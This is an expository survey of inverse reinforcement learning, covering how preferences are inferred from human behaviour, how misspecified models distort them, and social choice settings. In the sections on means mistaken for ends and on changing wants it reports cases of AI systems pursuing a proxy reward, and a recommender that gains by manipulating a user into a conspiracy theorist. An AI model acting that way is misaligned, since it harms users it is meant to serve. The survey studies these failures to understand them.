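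In another of their experiments, the longer route also led past a noodle shop, which was closed. Observers who didn't know whether the person was aware of this more often explained the detour by a false belief that the shop was open than by an attempt to avoid temptation. In a separate experiment, observers knew that the person had accurate information and had already seen two trips suggesting a preference for the café. They rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation. The same walk can therefore suggest a wish for noodles or a wish to avoid donuts, depending on what the observer knows about the person.

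### Long plans and limited foresight

Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to achieve an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans observe that a model that assumes the person enjoys dull work will predict 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if small errors in it lead to wrong predictions on two days, its accuracy falls to 98%. A method that selects models by accuracy will then select the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

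The details of the work might reveal its purpose. A student preparing for an exam, for instance, will spend more time on topics that are likely to come up. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but not decisive, because linguists expected language models built around the tree structure of grammar to predict text better than models that treated it as a plain sequence of words, and the simpler models did better. They suggest giving extra weight to predictions that are closely tied to the person's goals. In this example that would mean day 100, but an analyst must already know something about the goal to see why that day matters.

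The available data make long plans even harder to recognise. Internet services mostly have short records of many people, which don't show whether two people are pursuing different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Even a long record of one person can have systematic gaps. It may show a student reading course notes online every day, but not the exam or internship that follows.

People also differ from the standard models in how far ahead they look. A pedestrian who steps into the road may be willing to take risks, or may not have looked far enough ahead to see the danger. Kim and colleagues, whose pedestrian and driver models were described earlier, cite evidence that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and may stop considering a course of action once it involves a large loss. They therefore trained several policies that used the same reward function but summed its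 rewards over different numbers of steps, between 2 and 10 for the pedestrians. Another component learned how to mix these policies in each situation.

Allowing for limited foresight improved the predictions considerably, but it changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than retraining the same model on the same data did. Rewards from the limited-foresight model and the standard one had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two training runs of the limited-foresight model produced rewards with correlations of about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers.

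The best predictions came from a program that copied the participants' actions and had no reward function. It predicted 69% of the pedestrians' actions and 79% of the drivers', compared with 65% and 72% for the new model. The reward functions may still contain information that the actions alone do not show. In all ten road situations compared in the study, the inferred reward was higher for walking forward than for standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This is what we would expect of people who want to cross and are waiting for a gap in the traffic.

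### People who are still finding out

The standard models assume that people already know what they like. Someone new to a film service may try comedies, documentaries and thrillers before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommender that treats every early choice as a settled preference will infer a taste for variety.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines how much an observer can infer from such a person without seeing how much they enjoyed each film. The answer depends on how the person learns. They may be a *no-regret learner*, whose average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. This prediction will be wrong while the person experiments, but its average error will shrink as they learn.

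This does not tell the observer how the person ranks everything else. Suppose the person watches only thrillers from the beginning. They may love thrillers and dislike all other films, or they may like all films equally. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, and neither involves any regret. The paper proves that no method can guarantee that its average error about the full set of preferences shrinks to zero. If the service runs out of thrillers, the recommender has no basis for choosing between a comedy and a documentary.

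The observer does better with a person who chooses in the Boltzmann way, using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. This person keeps watching both comedies and documentaries, in proportions that reflect how much they like each. The observer can therefore recover the person's preferences by counting how often they choose each option, and the average error shrinks with more observations. Occasional poor choices are useful because they reveal how the person ranks the alternatives.

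The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann assumption is not a realistic account of limited human reasoning, because it requires the person to eventually estimate every reward perfectly. It also assumes that the person has a fixed taste to discover. But someone may come to like thrillers by watching them, in which case their early choices were not mistaken estimates of a taste they already had.

### Means mistaken for ends

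An assistant would mistake a means for an end if it assumed that the student who wants the grade enjoys revising. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the similar example of someone who dislikes vegetables but eats them for their health. An assistant would help this person more by finding a healthier ice cream than by cooking more vegetables.

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which confusing means with ends leads to the worst possible result, even though an assistant that values the means would at least take steps towards the end. The example has three states, which we can picture as a mountaineer's base camp, a steep slope and a summit. A day at base camp is worth 0, and each day there is only a 1% chance that the weather will allow a climb. A day on the slope is worth −1 and a day on the summit is worth 100, after which the mountaineer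 returns to camp. The best policy is to climb whenever possible and go on to the summit, which brings an average reward of about 0.97 a day.

Suppose a machine learns a reward function that is correct except that it gives the slope a reward of 2, because people are pleased to be on their way to the summit. Continuing to the summit earns an average of about 1 a day under this function, since the machine then has to wait a long time at base camp. Staying on the slope earns 2 a day, so the machine stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 a day, the lowest possible average.

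Here the machine receives the bonus every day it stays on the slope, whereas the potential-based shaping described earlier takes each bonus away on the next step.

Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of reward learning can cause this error. The method asks people to compare short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. People may also consider what the clip leads to. If they do, and the clips are only one step long, the learned reward of each state will equal its total future value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. In the three-state example, a machine that maximises this reward produces the worst possible result whenever the reward for the final goal is large enough. Longer clips reduce the confusion but do not remove it.

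A similar failure occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, a program trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. An AI that valued the one-minute exercises for their own sake might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

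They expect the problem to arise where people can reach the goal only rarely, but a machine can stay at an unpleasant intermediate step indefinitely. Their result about one-step clips also applies to other environments, but they prove severe harm only in the three-state example. They also admit that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases. The therapist is hypothetical, and a company would presumably notice and correct such obvious behaviour, but the AI might then pursue some other intermediate step.

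### Wants that change

All the examples so far assume that the person's wants stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has a different reward function for each state of mind, and an AI system's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another.

In one of their examples, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. Suppose the system judges every step by what Bob wants at the time. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

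Judging everything by Bob's original wants would avoid this, but it fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will then hate the life. If the assistant keeps serving his original ambition, it will go on encouraging him to write poetry. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose wants should count, and find a flaw in each:

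| Wants that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's wants at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The person's wants at the start | The system may hold the person to wants they would have outgrown |
| Wants the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help the person to develop better ones |
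| Wants at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Wants at this moment, ignoring later effects | The system may offer clickbait |
| One set of wants that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to justify the selection |
| All the wants the person might come to have, with none worse off | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

This problem is separate from the ambiguity discussed earlier, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the analyst knows every reward function the person could have and exactly how the system's actions would change them.

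We can combine all these reward functions into one that depends on the person's state of mind as well as the situation. But somebody would still have to decide how much Bob's satisfaction as a conspiracy theorist should count. The numbers in the example can't settle this, because the same numbers could describe Bob dreading exercise at first and then coming to love it, a change that many people would welcome.

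Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of the best outcome will work for every case of changing preferences. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without one. Their formal model can't directly represent what people want to want, though representing this might help in some cases. For example, a person might be glad to become someone who loves exercise but object to becoming a conspiracy theorist.

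For a short task such as a taxi journey, it seems reasonable to treat a person as having one reward function that an observer could try to find. This is much less plausible for someone's diet over many years. Carroll and colleagues describe a person with health problems who tells an assistant to refuse all their future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even a record of everything the person has ever eaten might not show which request the assistant should follow.

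## How much can a small error in the model distort the inferred preferences?

No model will capture everything about a person, so analysts need to know how far they can trust an approximate one. Under some conditions, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences, and analysts can keep improving the model until the remaining error is small enough, but under other conditions even a tiny error can reverse the inferred preferences.

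### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two behavioural models. The person's behaviour comes from a model g, and the analyst assumes a model f. Given unlimited data, the analyst settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if f were true:

f(inferred reward) = g(true reward).

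Skalse and Abate call an assumed model of behaviour, f, *robust* to the person's actual behaviour, g, if the reward function inferred using f is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. Equivalence can mean that the two functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and that the person never do anything f treats as impossible.

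| Assumed model | The best policies come out right if | The whole ranking comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly correct | No condition is enough |
| Boltzmann | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The person follows the model, perhaps with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The model would predict the same behaviour from some reward function with the same best policies | The person follows the model, perhaps with a different α |

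These conditions are necessary and sufficient, so each guarantee fails whenever its condition does. The only exception to the negative result for optimality is a single choice between two options, where knowing the better one determines the ranking.

Suppose a guest values cake at 2, fruit at 1 and cheese at 0. The guest takes cake at nine dinners out of ten and otherwise picks fruit or cheese at random. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly infer that cake is the guest's favourite, but will also wrongly infer that the guest likes fruit and cheese equally. This error matters only when there is no cake. The weaker guarantee fails for a student who puts off revising on most evenings, because the student's most frequent action is not the best one.

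A wrong β does little harm here, even though it greatly changed the program's confidence after three slices of cake. With unlimited data, an analyst who assumes twice the true β infers values half as large as the true ones, but their ranking stays the same.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate found this quite surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

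The student from earlier shows how it happens. The true discount factor is 0.9, and revising is worth 0.8 more than the film, which is why the student revises on 69% of evenings. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.91. As before, x is the value of revising minus the value of the film, and y the value of passing minus the value of failing. Every reward function with x + 0.91y = 0.8 now fits the records perfectly. An assistant then takes one of these functions and plans the student's evening with the correct discount factor:

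| Inferred value of passing (y) | Inferred value of revising over the film (x) | Advantage of revising at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.02 | 0.78 |
| 20 | −17.4 | 0.60 |
| 80 | −72 | 0 |
| 100 | −90.2 | −0.20 |

In the last row the assistant puts on the film, although the student prefers to revise. The analyst has explained the behaviour with a huge dislike of revising and a huge desire to pass, which almost cancel out, but they cancel correctly only at a discount factor of 0.91. A smaller error in the discount factor needs larger values to reverse the preference. At 0.901, y must exceed 800. If there is no limit on the values, any error in the discount factor, however small, can reverse the preference.

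Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose a commuter's behaviour shows that cycling is worth 1 more than taking the bus, and the analyst believes that 80% of mornings are dry when the true figure is 70%. One reward function that fits assigns 4 to a dry ride and −11 to a wet ride, relative to the bus, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 11 = 1. With the true probabilities, the same function makes cycling worth 0.5 less than the bus, so an assistant would choose the bus for the commuter.

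These examples need implausible values because the outcomes come so soon. Suppose the student's results arrive 100 days after the evening's revision, and the analyst correctly assumes that passing is worth 5. The student likes revising 1 less than watching the film and has a daily discount factor of 0.99. Revising is then worth −1 + 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.83 more than the film, so the student revises on 70% of evenings. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will calculate that the pass contributes only 0.66, and will attribute the remaining 0.17 to a preference for revising over the film. If the school then passes everyone, an assistant relying on this inference will get the books out even though the student would much rather watch the film.

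### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The 2023 results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct discount factors and transition probabilities would lead to similar rankings. To test this, they needed to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions with a *STARC metric*, which they had developed with others. They don't use the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of rewards because it has little to do with the consequences of acting on them. The STARC metric first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. These include potential-based shaping and shifting reward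 between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Among the versions of a reward function that differ only in these ways, the metric selects the one with the smallest numbers. It then rescales that version to length 1, because doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking either. The reward distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

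For a guest who chooses among the same three desserts at every dinner, this means subtracting the average value, rescaling and comparing:

| Inferred values of cake, fruit and cheese (true values 2, 1, 0) | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 15, 5 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

The inferred reward function in the first row is the furthest from the true one by the ordinary measure, yet a host could rely on it completely. A STARC distance of 0 means that the two functions give the same ranking, and 1 means that they give opposite rankings. A distance of 0.5 is already large, enough in the second row to get the guest's favourite dessert wrong. The distance also limits regret. When a machine switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward function rates at least as highly, the most that a person can lose is proportional to the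 STARC distance.

EPIC, an earlier and more widely used measure proposed by Adam Gleave and others in 2021, has a similar purpose. Skalse and Abate reject it for this problem because it is sensitive to how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. Two reward functions that give every policy the same average reward can have an EPIC distance close to 1.

Using the STARC distance, Skalse and Abate show that the hope expressed in 2023 cannot hold in general. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true of the transition probabilities. They prove this as in the student's table, by choosing rewards so large that the part that doesn't cancel dominates the rest.

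Skalse and Abate also show that a small change in behaviour from any cause, including the limited number of observations in a real dataset, can greatly distort the inferred preferences. Suppose one guest values cake, fruit and cheese at 0.002, 0.001 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.001 and 0.002. With β = 1, both guests take each dessert almost exactly a third of the time, and telling them apart would take millions of dinners. Yet the distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards, including the Boltzmann and entropy models. Requiring the rewards to have a certain overall size does not help, because adding 100 to the value of each dessert makes the numbers large but leaves the guests just as hard to tell apart.

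An analyst can disregard the small differences in this case only with some independent reason to think that the guest barely cares about dessert, and so would hardly mind the wrong one. The analyst cannot tell this from behaviour alone. In the Boltzmann model, a guest who barely cares and chooses reliably behaves just like one who cares a great deal and chooses unreliably. The STARC distance does not measure how much is at stake either, because it rescales every reward function to the same length.

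### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a negative result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They estimate the reward function's parameters, θ, by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the assumed action probabilities are right and grows as they become less accurate.

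The negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any assumed model, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired, but whose inferred parameters are still badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 prefers high ones. This person prefers low numbers but is also irrationally drawn to a tiny interval around 1. If the dataset contains only one choice, and that choice is 1, the analyst will infer that θ is close to 1. Yet the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model, because the interval is so small. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide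 with the exact actions in the dataset.

Their positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the data would single out the true θ if the analyst had the right model. The second is *strong log-concavity*: for every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, forms a dome that curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. It follows that the average squared error in θ is at most

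(2/c) × (average KL divergence in the states the person visits).

We can apply this to the two slices of cake. Let θ be the value of the small slice minus the value of the large one, somewhere between −1 and 1, and let β = 2. An indifferent guest has θ = 0 and would take the small slice half the time under the model, but politeness raises this to 60%. The analyst will infer a θ of 0.20, which is a mild error. If politeness has a similar effect on guests with other tastes, c is about 0.30 and the KL divergence is 0.020, so the theorem limits the error to 0.36. But if all guests took the small slice regardless of which they wanted, their behaviour would not vary with θ, the dome would be flat, and the theorem would not limit the error.

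Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is natural in many cases. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. They also give an exception in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve has two peaks.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether realistic biases cause large errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred reward rose with the error in the model, but less than proportionally and without sudden jumps. They found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player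 steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the analyst had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations of a simulated player who misjudged the physics or had not finished learning the game.

To test this with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the program that imitated the real players. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position of the landing pad.

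This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Only one number was unknown, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Someone studying what people want from a household assistant has many more unknowns and no such way to improve the model.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The two groups ask different questions, and their theorems do not contradict each other:

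| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues, positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Which reward functions | Every one that fits the behaviour | One that the data would single out under the right model |
| What counts as error | A different ranking of policies | A difference in the parameters |
| What the guarantee covers | The worst case over all true reward functions | The average over datasets from one person |

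In the student's table, the wrong discount factor causes serious error only in the rows with enormous values. The uniqueness assumption amounts to knowing which row is right. If the analyst knows that passing is worth 2, the estimate for revising is −1.02, negligibly different from the true value of −1. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique answer, and that the paper does not establish when log-concavity should hold. But they agree that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid their own worst cases, provided the true one is not excluded.

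A linear bound may also offer little reassurance, because the multiplier can be very large. Hong and colleagues give a formula for how far a wrong discount factor can move behaviour. In their grid worlds, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, a true value of 0.97 gives a limit of 500 on the KL divergence. Unless c is above 250, the resulting limit on the squared error is more than 4, the largest error that the experiment allowed. The theorem would not have predicted the small errors they observed in their experiments.

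Their measure of error also has a weakness. They acknowledge that a small difference in parameters can matter a great deal in some new environment, and that nobody can put a general limit on the resulting loss without knowing something about that environment.

### Biases that reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that departures from rational behaviour, which can cause errors in inference, can also provide information about preferences if the analyst models them correctly. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 randomly generated environments. At some strength, every bias allowed better inference than perfect rationality did, except one based on prospect theory, in which people perceive gains and losses unevenly.

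In a driving simulation, the simulated drivers differed in how much they cared about speed, and the analyst had to decide among four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the others merged. With the correct model, the analyst typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.50 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.25, the same as guessing, for those who planned seven. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about their preferences, because merging was the sensible manoeuvre for all of them.

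The benefit turns into a loss when the analyst uses the wrong model. In some cases, an analyst who treated a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

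In many cases, analysts who assumed the right type of bias did better than those who made the Boltzmann assumption, even if they had the strength of the bias wrong. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This suggests that an analyst with limited time should identify which biases are present before trying to measure them precisely. However, the evidence comes from simulated people with one known bias each. Chan and colleagues also say that an analyst still needs a precise model of a bias to gain information from it, rather than just limit the damage.

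### Errors that fade and errors that stay

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates a person learning which of four options is best over 2,000 choices, and an observer who misjudges how uncertain that person was at the start. The observer's errors are largest early on and generally shrink, because the person's experience gradually outweighs their initial beliefs.

Other errors do not shrink with more data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward function will also work elsewhere. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the program's loss has two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is proportional to the expert's own shortfall and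 remains however many demonstrations there are. This result is much milder than the worst cases above, since a program that learns from a nearly perfect expert will itself be nearly perfect.

However, it depends on the strong assumption that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A slightly confused expert may satisfy this, but a student who works hard before a deadline and puts things off the rest of the time may seem to want different things in each setting. Villin and colleagues also assume that the program has the correct transition probabilities, which removes one of the two dangers that Skalse and Abate identified.

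Villin and colleagues find that the loss from a wrong assumption about the expert's randomness grows with the square of the relative error, so an error of 20% can cause four times the loss of a 10% error. The same mistake was harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis. The results differ because Villin and colleagues have the program itself act with an entropy bonus. The mistake rescales the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but alters the balance between reward and bonus, so the program behaves too randomly or not randomly enough.

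The discount factor and the transition probabilities therefore deserve more care than β, at least when the data are plentiful. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, as Skalse and Abate note, so a single figure is hard to defend. Repeating the inference across the plausible range is safer, because it shows whether the conclusion changes. For the student who waits 100 days for the results, the inferred preference between revising and the film reverses at a daily discount factor of about 0.982, so an analyst who can only place the factor between 0.98 and 0.99 does not know which the student prefers.

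## Why is behaviour in company harder to interpret?

When someone is alone, their taste, knowledge and foresight largely explain which slice of cake they take. In company, the choice may also depend on what the other people will get, what they will think and what they are about to do. These influences can change the choice without changing the person's own tastes, which an assistant often needs to know.

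### A guest who never takes the largest slice

The economist Amartya Sen made this point with a guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if the host adds a large one. Standard choice theory rules this out, because a slice that is the best of three should still be the best after someone removes one of the other two. But the guest is consistently choosing as much cake as they can have without taking the largest piece.

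A program that uses the Boltzmann model would badly misread these dinners. In that model, adding a third slice never changes the relative odds of choosing the other two. If the host offers two slices at half the dinners and three at the rest, the best-fitting reward function assigns equal value to the small and medium slices and a far lower value to the large one, even though this guest would take the large one if left alone with all three.

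*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses a similar case, in which someone leaves the last apple on a table but takes one when there are more. The two choices look inconsistent only to an observer who ignores the available options and the person's motive. Many motives can make choices depend on the available options, so an analyst who notices the pattern still has to find out which motive explains it.

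Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a related conclusion in 2018 with their theorem about planners and reward functions.

What a person chooses depends on who else is present as well as on the options. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got it. The complaint makes sense only if the first boy wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of manners. A record of him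 choosing the small apple would not show that he wanted the large one.

Sen attacked the assumption that people act only from self-interest, which the economist Francis Edgeworth had called the first principle of economics. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts that Sen described choice as "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which personal welfare is only one.

Economists reply by describing the options more fully. If taking a medium slice when a larger one is on the plate counts as a different option from taking a medium slice when it is the largest there, the guest's choices are consistent. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) gives a formal version, in which a norm forbids certain options on each menu and the person chooses the best of those that remain.

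The reply works, and IRL can adopt it by making the menu part of the state, but the reward function may then have many more values to find. With ten sizes of slice, a reward function that ignores the menu has ten values, while one that treats each slice on each menu as a separate option has 5,110, spread over the 1,013 menus with at least two slices. The analyst then can't use a choice from one menu to predict a choice from another. To make such predictions, the analyst has to decide which features of a menu count, for example that being the largest slice matters and being the leftmost does not. That decision requires knowledge of table manners, which is the outside information that Sen said was necessary.

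### What other people add

A guest who likes large slices could take a small one for any of these reasons:

| Cause | Why the guest takes the small slice | When the guest would take the large one |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | They want the host to enjoy the large slice | The host dislikes cake |
| Fear of disapproval | They expect a frown | Nobody is watching |
| Reputation | They hope for another invitation | They will never see these people again |
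| Norm | People at this table leave the largest slice | The custom is different |
| Bargaining | They gave up the cake in return for first choice of the wine | There is nothing to trade |
| Power | The host is their employer | They are among equals |
| Guesses about others | They think the host is about to reach for the large slice | The host has already finished eating |

An analyst who has only seen the guest at one table with one host cannot tell these causes apart, but an assistant should treat them differently. A guest who wants the host to have more cake presumably wants the assistant to help with that, whereas a guest who gives way to an employer might welcome a chance not to.

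Sen distinguishes two kinds of concern for others. With *sympathy*, another person's misfortune makes you feel worse, so helping them also helps you. With *commitment*, you act on a principle even though it leaves you worse off. When someone acts from commitment, even a complete and accurate record of what they prefer to do would not show what is good for them.

### The polite guest and the one who likes small slices

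Suppose a guest values the large slice 1 more than the small one, but dislikes seeming greedy, which lowers the large slice's value by 2 when others are at the table. In company, the large slice is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 relative to the small one. Another guest does not care what anyone thinks and values the large slice 1 less than the small one. With β = 2, both guests take the small slice 88% of the time, so observing more of these dinners cannot change the odds between the two explanations.

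A single choice made in private can help distinguish a polite guest from one who likes small slices, which the dinners could not do. When nobody else will know, the polite guest takes the large slice with probability 0.88, while the guest who likes small slices takes it with probability 0.12. If the guest takes the large slice, the odds that the guest is polite rather than fond of small slices are multiplied by 7.4.

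The observation is useful, though, only if the guest believes the behaviour is private and the analyst still has a record of it. Experimenters can sometimes arrange this, and have tried to in studies of charitable giving, but a household assistant with a kitchen camera can't if the guest knows about the camera.

Company can also affect behaviour after it has gone. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated learners that moved around a small grid. Each step forward reduced a learner's reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 attempts. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square because it was no longer rewarded. Another learner had used the caregiver's feedback to train an internal model of approval, and it kept reaching the square as often as if the caregiver had stayed.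 An observer who arrived after the caregiver left would see this learner go to the square alone, despite the penalty for each step, and would naturally conclude that it had always liked green squares.

The same may be true of a guest whose parents taught them not to be greedy. If half of the penalty for seeming greedy remains when the guest is alone, the large slice is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and the guest picks at random. Taking the large slice then shifts the odds by only 4.2 to 1. If the whole penalty remains, private choices are no more informative than choices at dinner. It is also less clear then that the analyst has made a mistake, since a person who turns down the large slice when alone may regard the rule as their own.

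### When everyone is choosing at once

So far the host has only watched. If the host also makes choices, the analyst needs a *Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process to several people. Each person has their own reward function, and both the rewards and the next state can depend on what everyone does.

No policy in a game is best regardless of what the others do, so analysts usually assume that people have reached an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. A *quantal response equilibrium* allows for mistakes. Each person chooses in the Boltzmann way, using values averaged over what the others are likely to do. With two people, person 1 takes action a with a probability proportional to

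exp(β Σ π₂(b|s) Q₁(s, a, b)),

where the sum runs over the other person's actions b, and π₂ is the other person's policy. The same formula holds for person 2, so each policy depends on the other.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) explains why rewards are more ambiguous when agents interact, using two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. Each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. An observer who always sees them hunt hare might conclude that they prefer hare, when in fact each hunts hare because he expects the other to, and both would gain by switching to stag together.

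Suppose the observer sees both hunters always hunt stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, the observer learns only that a hunter whose partner hunts stag does not do better by hunting hare. The rewards when the partner hunts hare could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of reward functions that fit. Under one, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the hunters don't need to trust each other. Under the other, they could also settle into one hunting stag and the other hare. For one person acting alone, all the best policies are worth the same, but different equilibria of a game can have different values, so the observer can also be wrong about whether the hunters are doing well.

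Some randomness in behaviour helps, because it shows what people do when things go differently. In a numerical example, Freihaut and Ramponi have one hunter with β = 0.5 who hunts stag 78% of the time and another with β = 1 who does so 89% of the time. Suppose the analyst knows both values of β and knows that the game is symmetric. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. The frequencies give

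0.89x − 0.11y = 2.53 and 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.09,

so x is about 3 and y about 1, as they should be.

However, these differences only compare a hunter's own actions and don't show how a hunter feels about what the partner does. Suppose each hunter gets 5 more whenever the partner hunts hare, perhaps because hare hunters share their catch. The bonus is the same whichever animal the hunter chooses, so x, y and all the behaviour stay the same. But if both hunt hare, each now gets 6, compared with 3 if both hunt stag, so an adviser to the pair should now recommend hare instead of stag. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) point out in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* that changes of this kind preserve the equilibria of a game but can change which outcome is best for the players overall. Similarly, a guest's choice of slice can't reveal whether they mind the host smoking.

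Behaviour leaves many more rewards undetermined when several people act together. For one person, it leaves only one number per state undetermined. In a single state, two people with five actions each have 25 combinations of actions and therefore 50 rewards, one for each person in each combination, but their behaviour supplies only eight numbers. With four people, there are 2,500 rewards and behaviour supplies 16 numbers. Freihaut and Ramponi show that methods designed for one person can recover only the average reward of each action, taken over what the other people usually do. The amount of data required by their guarantee also grows exponentially with the number of people.

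### More than one equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi rely on quantal response equilibria being unique, so that a reward function predicts only one pattern of behaviour. This is true in their example, but *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) notes that such equilibria, though they always exist, need not be unique. If both hunters had β = 4, for instance, they could settle on hunting stag almost every time or about 3% of the time, with the same rewards.

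Yang and colleagues show how a group can move from one equilibrium to another. In one of their games, a player at first chooses the first of two options 5% of the time. If the player's choices become much more random for a while and then return to their original level of randomness, the player ends up choosing that option 99.7% of the time. Nobody's rewards have changed, but an analyst with records from before and after would probably conclude that the player's preferences had changed.

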